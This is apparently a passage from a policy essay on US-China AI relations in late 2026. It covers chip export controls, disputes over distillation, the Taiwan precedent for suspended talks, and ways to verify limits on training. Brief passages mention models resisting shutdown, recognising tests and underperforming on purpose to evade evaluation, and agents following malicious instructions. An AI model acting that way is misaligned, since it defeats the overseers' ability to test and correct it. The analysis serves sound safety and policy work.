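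The reply is correct about motives, but some kinds of influence are more harmful than others. If WAICO taught officials in 38 countries to test models for hacking ability, China would gain influence and everyone would be safer. China might gain just as much by having WAICO teach them to make chatbots report dissidents, which would be awful. Even a rule on "human control" could be helpful or harmful, since Chatham House thinks that in China the phrase effectively means control by Party bodies such as the internet regulator.

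Developing countries are also less easily led than either side's rhetoric implies. Basu wrote in May that they had not backed Beijing's new institutions, but 37 governments signed up within three months, so that judgment no longer holds. Signing required little of them, though, and the CCTV report stressed that members remain free to work with anyone else. Basu's other prediction, that developing countries won't fully adopt the Chinese view of the state, seems more likely to hold. Indian start-ups, for example, use Chinese models, but India's government has not joined WAICO.

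### Could rival institutions use the same standards?

Rival AI organisations could refer to the same standards, as rival organisations in other fields already do. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have had a joint committee on AI since 2017, which includes Chinese and American experts. In Shanghai, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for mutually recognised standards on testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability, according to Caixin Global. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), based on 714 documents from international organisations, recommends working on one specific field at a time without first agreeing on broad principles.

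This would avoid most of the political disagreement. China and Britain might well share a standard for testing whether a model resists being shut down, even though they are very unlikely to share one for what a chatbot may say about Tiananmen.

Recognising each other's tests is harder than writing a common text, because each side must believe that the other's laboratory gets the right answer. Open-weight models offer a cheap way to find out:

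1. The British institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory each download the same published model, for example Kimi K3.
2. Each runs the same shutdown test on its own computers, with the same settings.
3. They exchange scores and look for the cause of any difference, such as how they phrased the instructions.
4. They rewrite the procedure until independent teams get similar results, then publish it.

Neither side would reveal a secret model or have to join the other's organisation. The testing network could adopt the finished procedure in London, and WAICO could adopt it in Shanghai. Agreement on Kimi K3 would not prove that either laboratory was honest about an unpublished model.

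Kenya is the only founding member of both groups. It has no frontier developer to protect and, like most countries, will use models from both powers. A Kenyan regulator would have a practical reason to ask both groups for one test report in one format, and could do so without either group having to invite the other.

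## How chip controls, copying disputes and Taiwan obstruct cooperation

Shared safety tests would require Chinese and American engineers to work together, and three disputes make that harder. The United States limits China's access to AI chips, accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, and sells arms to Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Since 2022, the chip and copying disputes have mostly limited what the two governments can do together, while the dispute over Taiwan has stopped them from talking at all.

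### Four years of chip controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making them. Later rules have mostly closed gaps in earlier ones. Nvidia designed slower chips for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the department restricted those too. Chinese companies also rented chips in foreign data centres, which the rules on shipments did not clearly cover.

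In December 2025 President Trump loosened the controls by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, by then Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence.

The newest US chip rule covers rented computing power. Washington announced it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of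 total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles.

An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. At 40 percent of top speed, that many chips would need more than nine months to repeat the largest Chinese training run of 2025. Below the threshold, Chinese companies can rent enough foreign computing power to serve many customers, but not enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

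Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Officials fear that advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand will end up in China, so exporters also need licences to send them there unless the buyer is American. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are founding members of WAICO, so China can cite the rule when it tells other members that the United States wants to keep AI from them.

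### Do the controls help or hurt safety talks?

Supporters argue that the controls give American developers time to make powerful AI safe before China has it, and give American diplomats something to trade. There is good evidence that the controls have slowed China. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie, who admitted early in 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". It also cites an estimate that the United States would have more than ten times China's computing power if it exported no advanced chips.

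The extra time improves safety only if developers use it for safety work. Some American companies paused training in 2026, but Trump opposes rules that would require them to pause. A company that slows down to be careful may also lose its lead to an American rival long before a Chinese one catches up.

The evidence that the controls give the United States bargaining power is weaker. In September 2025 Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. China answered with sweeping controls on rare earths, and in November each side suspended its measure for a year. This shows that the two governments can trade controls away, but the United States got minerals for its concession and nothing on safety. American officials had refused to negotiate over technology controls at the Geneva AI talks, so they could not use the controls to win concessions there.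 China also seems less eager than expected for the chips on offer. Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as Chinese companies try to build their own chips.

Critics say the controls convince Beijing that safety rules are another means of holding China back. Chinese officials do say this about the controls themselves. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry accuses the United States of overstretching national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries. Xi had made the same complaint about national security in his Shanghai speech. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, but also asked for consultation.

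These statements attack export controls. They don't describe tests for dangerous models or warnings about incidents as a plot against China, so the critics are extrapolating. The extrapolation is reasonable for a cap on training compute, which would restrict the same thing as the chip controls, but much weaker for an exchange of warnings.

What China did after each round is better evidence than what it said.

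| American step | China's response | Contact on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first broad controls on AI chips | Complaint to the World Trade Organization in December | No government AI talks existed |
| October 2023: controls on the slower chips | Export licences for graphite, announced three days later | China attended the Bletchley Park summit two weeks later and agreed to AI talks in November |
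| December 2024: controls on high-speed memory, and about 140 more companies on the blacklist | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US the next day | No second Geneva round, but there had been none since May anyway |
| November 2026: limits on rented chips | Threat of countermeasures | Xi met Trump two days after the threat |

China retaliated through trade but not visibly through the AI talks. In 2023 it launched its Global AI Governance Initiative the day after the new chip controls and used it to object to technological monopolies and coercive measures, but it still went to Bletchley Park. Four cases are a small sample, but they suggest that chip controls affect how much China will agree to more than whether it attends.

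### The quarrel over copying

A shortage of chips also gives Chinese developers a reason to train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. If the answers include the reasoning, the weaker model can learn the method too. This takes far less computing power than finding the method by trial and error, and AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

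The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

In September, the US government made a broader accusation in a joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, called "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. They say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

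Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been public since January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The general charge is still credible, since several American companies have made it independently, but calling distillation "core" is probably too strong. Chan argues that distillation alone can't explain how close Kimi K3 came to the best American models, and also credits Chinese talent and investment.

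China's commerce ministry replied the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a neutral and common technique, said American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly". Its reply didn't address the fake accounts. Two months earlier, the ministry had discussed harsher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, so it evidently doesn't regard all distillation as harmless.

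The dispute over copying makes joint testing especially difficult. The American agencies advise companies to watch for anomalous accounts and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. A Chinese institute testing an American model for dangerous abilities would send thousands of systematic questions, as copiers do, so the company might block it or give it altered answers that made the results wrong. A list of approved testers would solve this. Agreeing on access to a model's reasoning would be harder, because testers want to read it for signs that the model recognises a test, while companies want to hide it from copiers.

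Distillation can also spread abilities without safeguards. A developer who copies a model's answers about hacking doesn't have to copy its refusals.

### Proposals against Chinese models

Most proposals in Washington aim to reduce Americans' use of Chinese models. *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, describes one from November 2026. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* lists several older ones.

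| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies | In force since October |
| Make US companies say publicly that they use Chinese models | Under discussion |
| Sanction companies for distilling American models | Bessent raised it in July |
| Let US companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Considered in 2025, not adopted |
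| Put more Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, its export blacklist | Considered; Zhipu has been on it since January 2025 |

According to Reuters' sources, the administration likes the disclosure idea partly because it would discourage Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The White House has also excluded open-weight models from its voluntary scheme for reviewing new models before release. Chan told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

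Congress is more hawkish. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and good enough. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argue the models are worse, because people can adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they came from. They also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

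The comparison explains how dependence grows better than it explains what China could do with it. Telecoms equipment usually needs updates from its maker, while a downloaded model keeps working without them. Airbnb, one of the companies the committees investigated, said it ran its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. A hidden flaw in a model run this way could still cause harm, but the Chinese developer can't switch the model off or read the data.

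Safety rules should not depend on a developer's nationality. Zhipu's managers returned to open release partly because they wanted American customers, so access to the American market is one of the few things the United States can offer a Chinese developer in return for better safeguards. A ban on Chinese models would remove that incentive. The United States could keep it by allowing American cloud companies to host only models that pass a published test, regardless of where they come from. Beijing would also find it harder to describe that rule as suppression.

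### The case that Chinese AI is the threat

Remler makes the most serious argument against treating China as a partner in AI safety. He thinks the biggest risks come from the political system that builds Chinese models. The Party can use the models directly for weapons, censorship and spying, and can also benefit as they spread abroad and others come to depend on them. He writes that China's AI rules are "an instrument of political control" and not about safety in the Western sense. He allows that the wish of some in the safety community to cooperate with Beijing on shared risks may have merits on narrow technical questions, but calls it "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses AI safety.

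He also wants officials to judge Chinese models by what they can do instead of how far they trail American ones, because a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if a better one exists. Remler points to weak safeguards, citing a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. He expected Chinese models to start seriously helping hackers in 2026. The autumn's attacks and Zhipu's September model support his prediction.

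Remler's point about absolute danger is right, but it is at least as good an argument for talks as for rivalry. His first recommendation is that the Commerce Department assess each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. By then the weights are public, so Washington would still have to persuade the developer or the Chinese government not to release a dangerous model.

His account of Chinese motives is stronger on content rules than on the dangers both countries share. A party that uses AI for political control still has reasons to fear a pandemic or an AI system nobody can stop. *Red Lines* also leaves uncontrolled AI largely to other researchers, because that risk isn't specific to China. Its six recommendations mostly call for more testing, warnings and reports about Chinese models. None of them would prevent talks, and American negotiators could use all of this information.

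### How Taiwan stopped the arms-control talks

On 6 November 2023 American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. On 17 July 2024 China said it would not hold another round for now, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages that Washington had approved since the first round of nuclear talks, worth a little over $1 billion in total. They consisted of electronics, fighter-jet parts, drones and loitering munitions (small weapons that circle until they find a target), none of which had any connection with nuclear weapons. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said China would keep communicating about arms control only if the United States respected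 its "core interests". The State Department replied that China's decision increased the risk of an arms race.

China gave up little by suspending the nuclear talks, since it has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and has never been keen to discuss them. Because the United States wanted the talks more, China could also hope for something on Taiwan in return. Beijing could use the same tactic with the AI talks whenever it thinks Washington values them more. It would be less likely to suspend them if they gave China something it would miss, such as early warning of an escaped American model.

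The suspension didn't end all contact on nuclear risks. In September 2024 China gave the Pentagon advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, and in November Xi and Biden agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. Apparently the two countries can still exchange short warnings and presidential promises during a dispute that stops their experts from meeting. This is mildly encouraging for the AI incident channel, but less so for the regular technical work that would make it useful.

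### Why the 2026 talks survived

In the autumn of 2026 both governments had plenty of excuses to abandon their AI talks. American agencies published their accusations about distillation 12 days before the first AI talks in New York. China's commerce ministry rejected them but said in the same statement that it was willing to discuss AI. The DeepSeek ban followed in October and the chip rule in November.

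A spying scandal added to the strain. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman whom news reports describe as an alleged spy. She had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent said the affair didn't come up when Trump met Xi.

The simplest explanation is that Trump and Xi get on. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a hug at the airport, where Xi had not welcomed any other foreign leader since taking power. Trump told Xi that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That is worrying for anyone hoping for a lasting arrangement, because it ties good relations to both men staying in power.

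Institutions also exist, but they look weak. A new Board of Trade first met on 13 November, and Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng have a regular channel. Yet the American side has departed from its normal procedures. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issues export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November chip rule (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Bessent's department therefore helped write a new restriction on China while he was leading the AI talks with it.

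Trump also suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments responded by listing the steps they had taken since 2024. If Trump was right, the wish for good relations was holding back the chip controls, whereas the usual worry is that the controls obstruct cooperation.

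Shared interest in trade probably does more to keep the AI talks going than friendship between Trump and Xi. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, the two sides want to finish tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, and Trump wants China to buy more American farm products. Biden and Xi were not as friendly, but they also agreed to AI talks a month after a new round of chip controls. The talks have required little of either government so far, which makes them easy to continue. Still, the two presidents decide how much friction to tolerate, and no AI arrangement has yet had to work without their support.

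Arms sales to Taiwan haven't tested the talks either. A $14 billion package was still on hold in late September, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). That is more than 13 times the value of the sales that preceded the 2024 suspension. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) reports that analysts think Washington could wait because the presidents had two more meetings planned that year. A large sale might not end the talks. Washington approved about $11 billion in arms sales in December 2025, and China responded with sanctions on American defence companies and military exercises around the island, but Trump still visited Beijing in May. China had no AI dialogue to suspend at that time, however.

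The last planned meeting is in Miami in mid-December. After that, the reasons for restraint weaken quickly. The trade truce expires in January, a new Congress with Democratic majorities takes office, and data centres that serve Chinese customers reach their licence deadline in February. If Washington approves the arms package in the same months, Beijing will have several grievances at once and no planned summit that a dispute could disrupt. The two governments could agree in writing in Miami to keep the AI incident channel open even when they suspend other talks.

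## How an agreement with China could be checked

If Trump and Xi agreed in Miami to keep the incident channel open, each government would soon notice if the other stopped answering. A limit on training AI models is much harder to check. A government could break it inside a closed building, and its rival might find out only when the model was in use.

### Why trust is not enough

When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too (AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). Chinese officials presumably have the same doubt about Washington. In a stag hunt, each country pauses only if it thinks the other probably will too. Good checks can make each more confident that the other will pause, even if the two governments dislike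 each other.

The checks also have to work quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frontier at which development was paused, and the less time the other side has to respond. In the paper's example, the two countries can sustain the pause for about 19 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the monitoring cost extends it to almost 32. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that cheaper monitoring can make an agreement last longer.

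According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm four things: that developers trained their models as they declared, that the models pass the agreed tests, that known data centres were used for nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. The table lists the main ways to do this.

| Method | What it measures | Who does it | Readiness in late 2026 |
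|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How many AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are | Chipmakers and owners report to an inspectorate | Partial |
| Inspecting data centres | Which chips are there and whether they stay | Joint or foreign inspectors | Ready, if governments allow access |
| Monitoring hardware | What the chips compute | Devices that both sides have examined | Several years away |
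| Joint or mirrored tests | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | National testing institutes | Ready for open-weight models only |
| Protecting whistleblowers | What employees have seen | Staff, through a secure channel | Simple to set up, effect uncertain |
| National intelligence | Large sites, purchases, communications | Each country's own agencies | In use |

### Counting chips

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors for the most advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Because so few companies are involved, an inspectorate could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

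Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

Inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so faking a nearby location would require copying the chip's secret key into another device near the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, rates this method as not invasive because a rival learns only roughly where the chips are. Owners could also give inspectors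 a video tour, but IAPS warns that owners could fake the footage with AI.

Chinese-made chips are the largest gap in any count, because they do not have to pass through TSMC or cross a border. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. That is only about 1 to 2 percent of American output, but it is equivalent to roughly 150,000 to 400,000 of the older H100s, enough for several very large training runs. A complete count would need inspectors in Chinese chip factories, and Beijing would fear that the inspectors would help Washington tighten its export controls.

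### Inspecting data centres

Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. These measures would show whether chips had left the building but would reveal very little about what the chips were computing.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests putting auditors inside AI companies. Most of these companies already save logs of their experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes. Auditors who could read these records would be very hard to fool, but they would also learn how the company builds its models. It is hard to imagine Anthropic giving Chinese auditors this access, or DeepSeek giving it to American ones, after the quarrel over distillation.

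According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), even modest inspections can reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. A government that fears revealing this will restrict access. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, so the other side demands more access.

No technical rule determines how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required on-site inspections.

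### Hardware that reports what chips do

Monitoring devices could be placed inside AI chips, on the cables between them or on the power supply. Some leading chips already have security features that could help. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China and the United States would therefore each have to trust chips from the other's companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei.

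Devices outside the chip can be simpler, so both sides could examine them or build them together. Harack and colleagues describe a system that would work roughly like this:

1. A device on the network records the data passing between chips and calculates a short code from it, called a cryptographic commitment. The code doesn't reveal the data, but if anyone changed the data, it would no longer match.
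2. The company gives the codes to the other side and keeps the data.
3. Later it loads the data, including the model, into a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, then check whether the training followed the rules.
5. Both governments receive only the result, for example that the run stayed below the limit.

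If the system worked perfectly, a rival would learn almost nothing else. A cheat could tamper with the devices, disguise forbidden training as permitted work or use chips that have no device attached. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, but other methods would be needed to detect undeclared chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enclosing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a small processor that could report or limit the chip's total training compute. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a case used only for reporting needn't prevent tampering as long as inspectors could see that it had happened.

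None of this is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around such hardware until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort, though they think the network devices might take only months to build. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, notes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better devices would let the data centres turn back on.

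### Testing models without sharing them

Two institutes can already run the same test on an open-weight model and compare scores. For a closed model, a neutral data centre could run one country's questions on the other country's model. Both the questions and the weights would stay secret, but a rival would still learn from the results what the model can do.

A developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. The codes from training would help expose the substitution. A model that performed badly on purpose would be harder to catch, and some models already show signs of recognising tests.

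It is also unclear which American and Chinese institutions would work together on this. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither country has a clearly empowered institution for evaluating frontier models. The American process set up in June 2026 is voluntary and focuses on hacking. In China, at least seven ministries and agencies have a stake, along with the armed forces.

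### Insiders and spies

A large secret training run needs many people to keep quiet. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent. With 20 people it is 18 percent, so the obvious way to cheat is to use a small, loyal team. An inspectorate could limit what rivals learned by accepting private reports about violations and no other information.

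Protecting the person who reports is the harder problem. An engineer in Hangzhou who told foreign inspectors about a military project could go to prison for leaking state secrets, and an American with a security clearance would face prosecution too. Each country would have to exempt such reports from its secrecy laws. This would be especially difficult for China, whose legal system gives employees little protection from the state.

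Countries can spy on each other's data centres without permission, though this works best on large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts (MW) in its sample but missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may do better. But an agency that finds a violation may not want to reveal how it did so, and other countries would then have to take its word.

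### A worked example: declaring runs above 10²⁶ FLOPs

The United States and China could agree to notify each other before any training run above 10²⁶ operations. China's draft export controls already use that threshold as one of their criteria, so Chinese companies may soon have to calculate how many operations their training runs use even without an agreement. In 2025, the rule would have covered xAI's Grok 4 but no Chinese model.

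Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Training usually reaches well under half of top speed, so assume 40 percent. A day has 86,400 seconds, and the number of chips multiplied by the number of days must be

10²⁶ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take. The power figures and descriptions follow Koopmanschap and Barten, who put 10,000 H100s at about 10 MW.

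| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Power | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to hide |
| 30,000 | 98 days | 30 MW | A medium-sized building with big cooling towers |
| 10,000 | 293 days | 10 MW | A small building with oddly large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like a supermarket's |
| 100 | 80 years | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container |

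A company that wanted to finish in about three months would need a 30 MW site. If 10,000 chips need about 2,000 square metres, as Koopmanschap and Barten report, 30,000 chips would need about 6,000 square metres, a little less than a football pitch. Satellites could easily detect a site that size. A company that wanted to stay under 10 MW at a single site would need almost ten months.

These figures assume nobody is trying to hide. A government could put the chips inside a working aluminium smelter, where neither the power use nor the cooling would stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten say outsiders can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The million or so untraced chips would be enough for about 33 such three-month runs at once.

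The agreement would therefore need a way to challenge suspicious sites. In a similar scheme that Daley describes, a joint secretariat compares companies' tamper-evident records with the chip inventory and asks for access if they don't match. It has to do this while the training run is under way, because by the time the model exists, someone may have copied it.

### How the threshold loses its force

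The easiest way to avoid detection is to spread the training run across many sites. Thirty sites with 1,000 chips each could do the same training in 98 days if the connections between them were good enough, and each would look like an ordinary commercial building. There are somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 known data centres of at least that size worldwide. A company could also divide the work among several firms or countries. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of searching for rogue data centres.

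Training is also getting more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which 3,300 chips can do in 98 days. The site would draw about 3 MW, too little for satellites to spot reliably, and the run wouldn't have to be declared.

An H100 does twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek has used in training, as with 16-bit numbers, so a training run would need half as many chips. Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run, by distilling a stronger model or by giving their model more time to reason when people use it.

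Negotiators could lower the threshold, but the rule would then cover more sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which about 300 H100s could reach in 98 days. It would also restrict dangerous research to slow efficiency gains. Checking what researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that work on such checks could help people evade them.

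### China's record with inspectors

China has accepted foreign inspectors before, but more readily on some terms than others. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. The treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, but China only has to admit inspectors to civilian sites that it volunteers. Its compliance is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat inspectors who could choose where to go.

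The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent. China ratified it in April 1997 and had received 710 on-site inspections by March 2025, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That is about 25 a year. China has received more inspections than any other member, according to a government white paper reprinted by China Daily. Many were at commercial plants whose chemicals, like data centres, have both peaceful and military uses. The office that handles the treaty day to day is in the industry ministry, which also runs China's benchmark for AI safety. Some Chinese officials therefore already know how to host foreign inspectors without giving away a company's secrets.

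China also benefits from this treaty, because international inspectors oversee the destruction of chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. The treaty's inspectorate reports that more than 105,000 of the over 127,000 declared weapons have been destroyed (OPCW, 2024). No member has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another, which would be the treaty's hardest test.

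The nuclear test ban shows what happens when such a right doesn't exist yet. China and the United States signed the treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it is not in force. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020, which China called completely groundless (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The treaty's monitoring network had recorded two tiny tremors 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These tremors were far below that, so the CTBTO, which runs the network, couldn't tell what caused them (CTBTO, 2026). The treaty has procedures for settling such disputes, but nobody can use them until it enters into force.

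If monitoring for an AI rule could not detect sites using less than 10 MW, the two countries would argue over every suspicious 5 MW building. The rule would need surprise inspections from the first day, and they have little experience of these with each other.

China also resists limits that would fix it in second place. In 2026, according to Newsday, its envoy said that because China's arsenal is smaller, it was "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible" to expect the country to join three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. China is also behind in computing power, so it may object to a cap on training for the same reason. It should find a notification rule easier to accept, since that would limit nobody and would mostly give Beijing information about American training runs.

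### What open weights put beyond checking

Inspectors can't track a model's weights once they are published, so checks on training have to happen before release. Inspectors also can't use a compute threshold to detect later changes to the model.

Removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute. The House committees estimated that doing this to a Zhipu model would cost a few thousand dollars. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, $3,000 buys about 2 × 10²¹ operations, almost 50,000 times less than the threshold in the example. A rule strict enough to catch this work would also cover a large share of the world's ordinary AI work.

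Governments can test a published model themselves, but by then a violation cannot be undone. To stop the release of models that help to make pathogens, they would need to see the test results while the weights were still private. That would require either the neutral data centre or a great deal of trust in the developer's own government.

### Which checks each level needs

The four levels of taking part need very different amounts of checking.

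| Level | What a government would want to know | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Whether officials attend | None |
| Sharing information | Whether a warning is true, and whether the other side kept one back | Server addresses and logs; national intelligence |
| Common standards | Whether developers ran the tests and reported them honestly | Mirrored tests of open models; whistleblowers; later, a neutral data centre for closed ones |
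| Binding limits | Whether anyone is training in secret | A chip register that includes Chinese factories; inspectors with a right to surprise visits; monitoring hardware; intelligence |

Governments could manage the first two levels and part of the third with what they have now. A binding limit is possible today only in the crude form of shutting data centres down and watching them.

A notification rule would only require the two governments to share information, but an undeclared training run is as hard to find as a forbidden one. The governments could still accept weaker checks at first, because missing one run would do less harm than it would under a cap. They could start with a voluntary trial in which each declares its large runs and the other compares the list with the satellite images it already collects. Mistakes in the trial would matter little, and engineers would learn which sites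 they tend to miss.

Scientists could start work on verification methods before diplomats agree on anything. An international group of experts spent two decades testing methods that later went into the nuclear test ban. Similar work has begun for AI. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which calls for research on methods both countries can trust for checking AI commitments. The AI work would have to move much faster than the nuclear work did, because at the rate of progress assumed above, a threshold of 10²⁶ would lose most of its effect in about two years.
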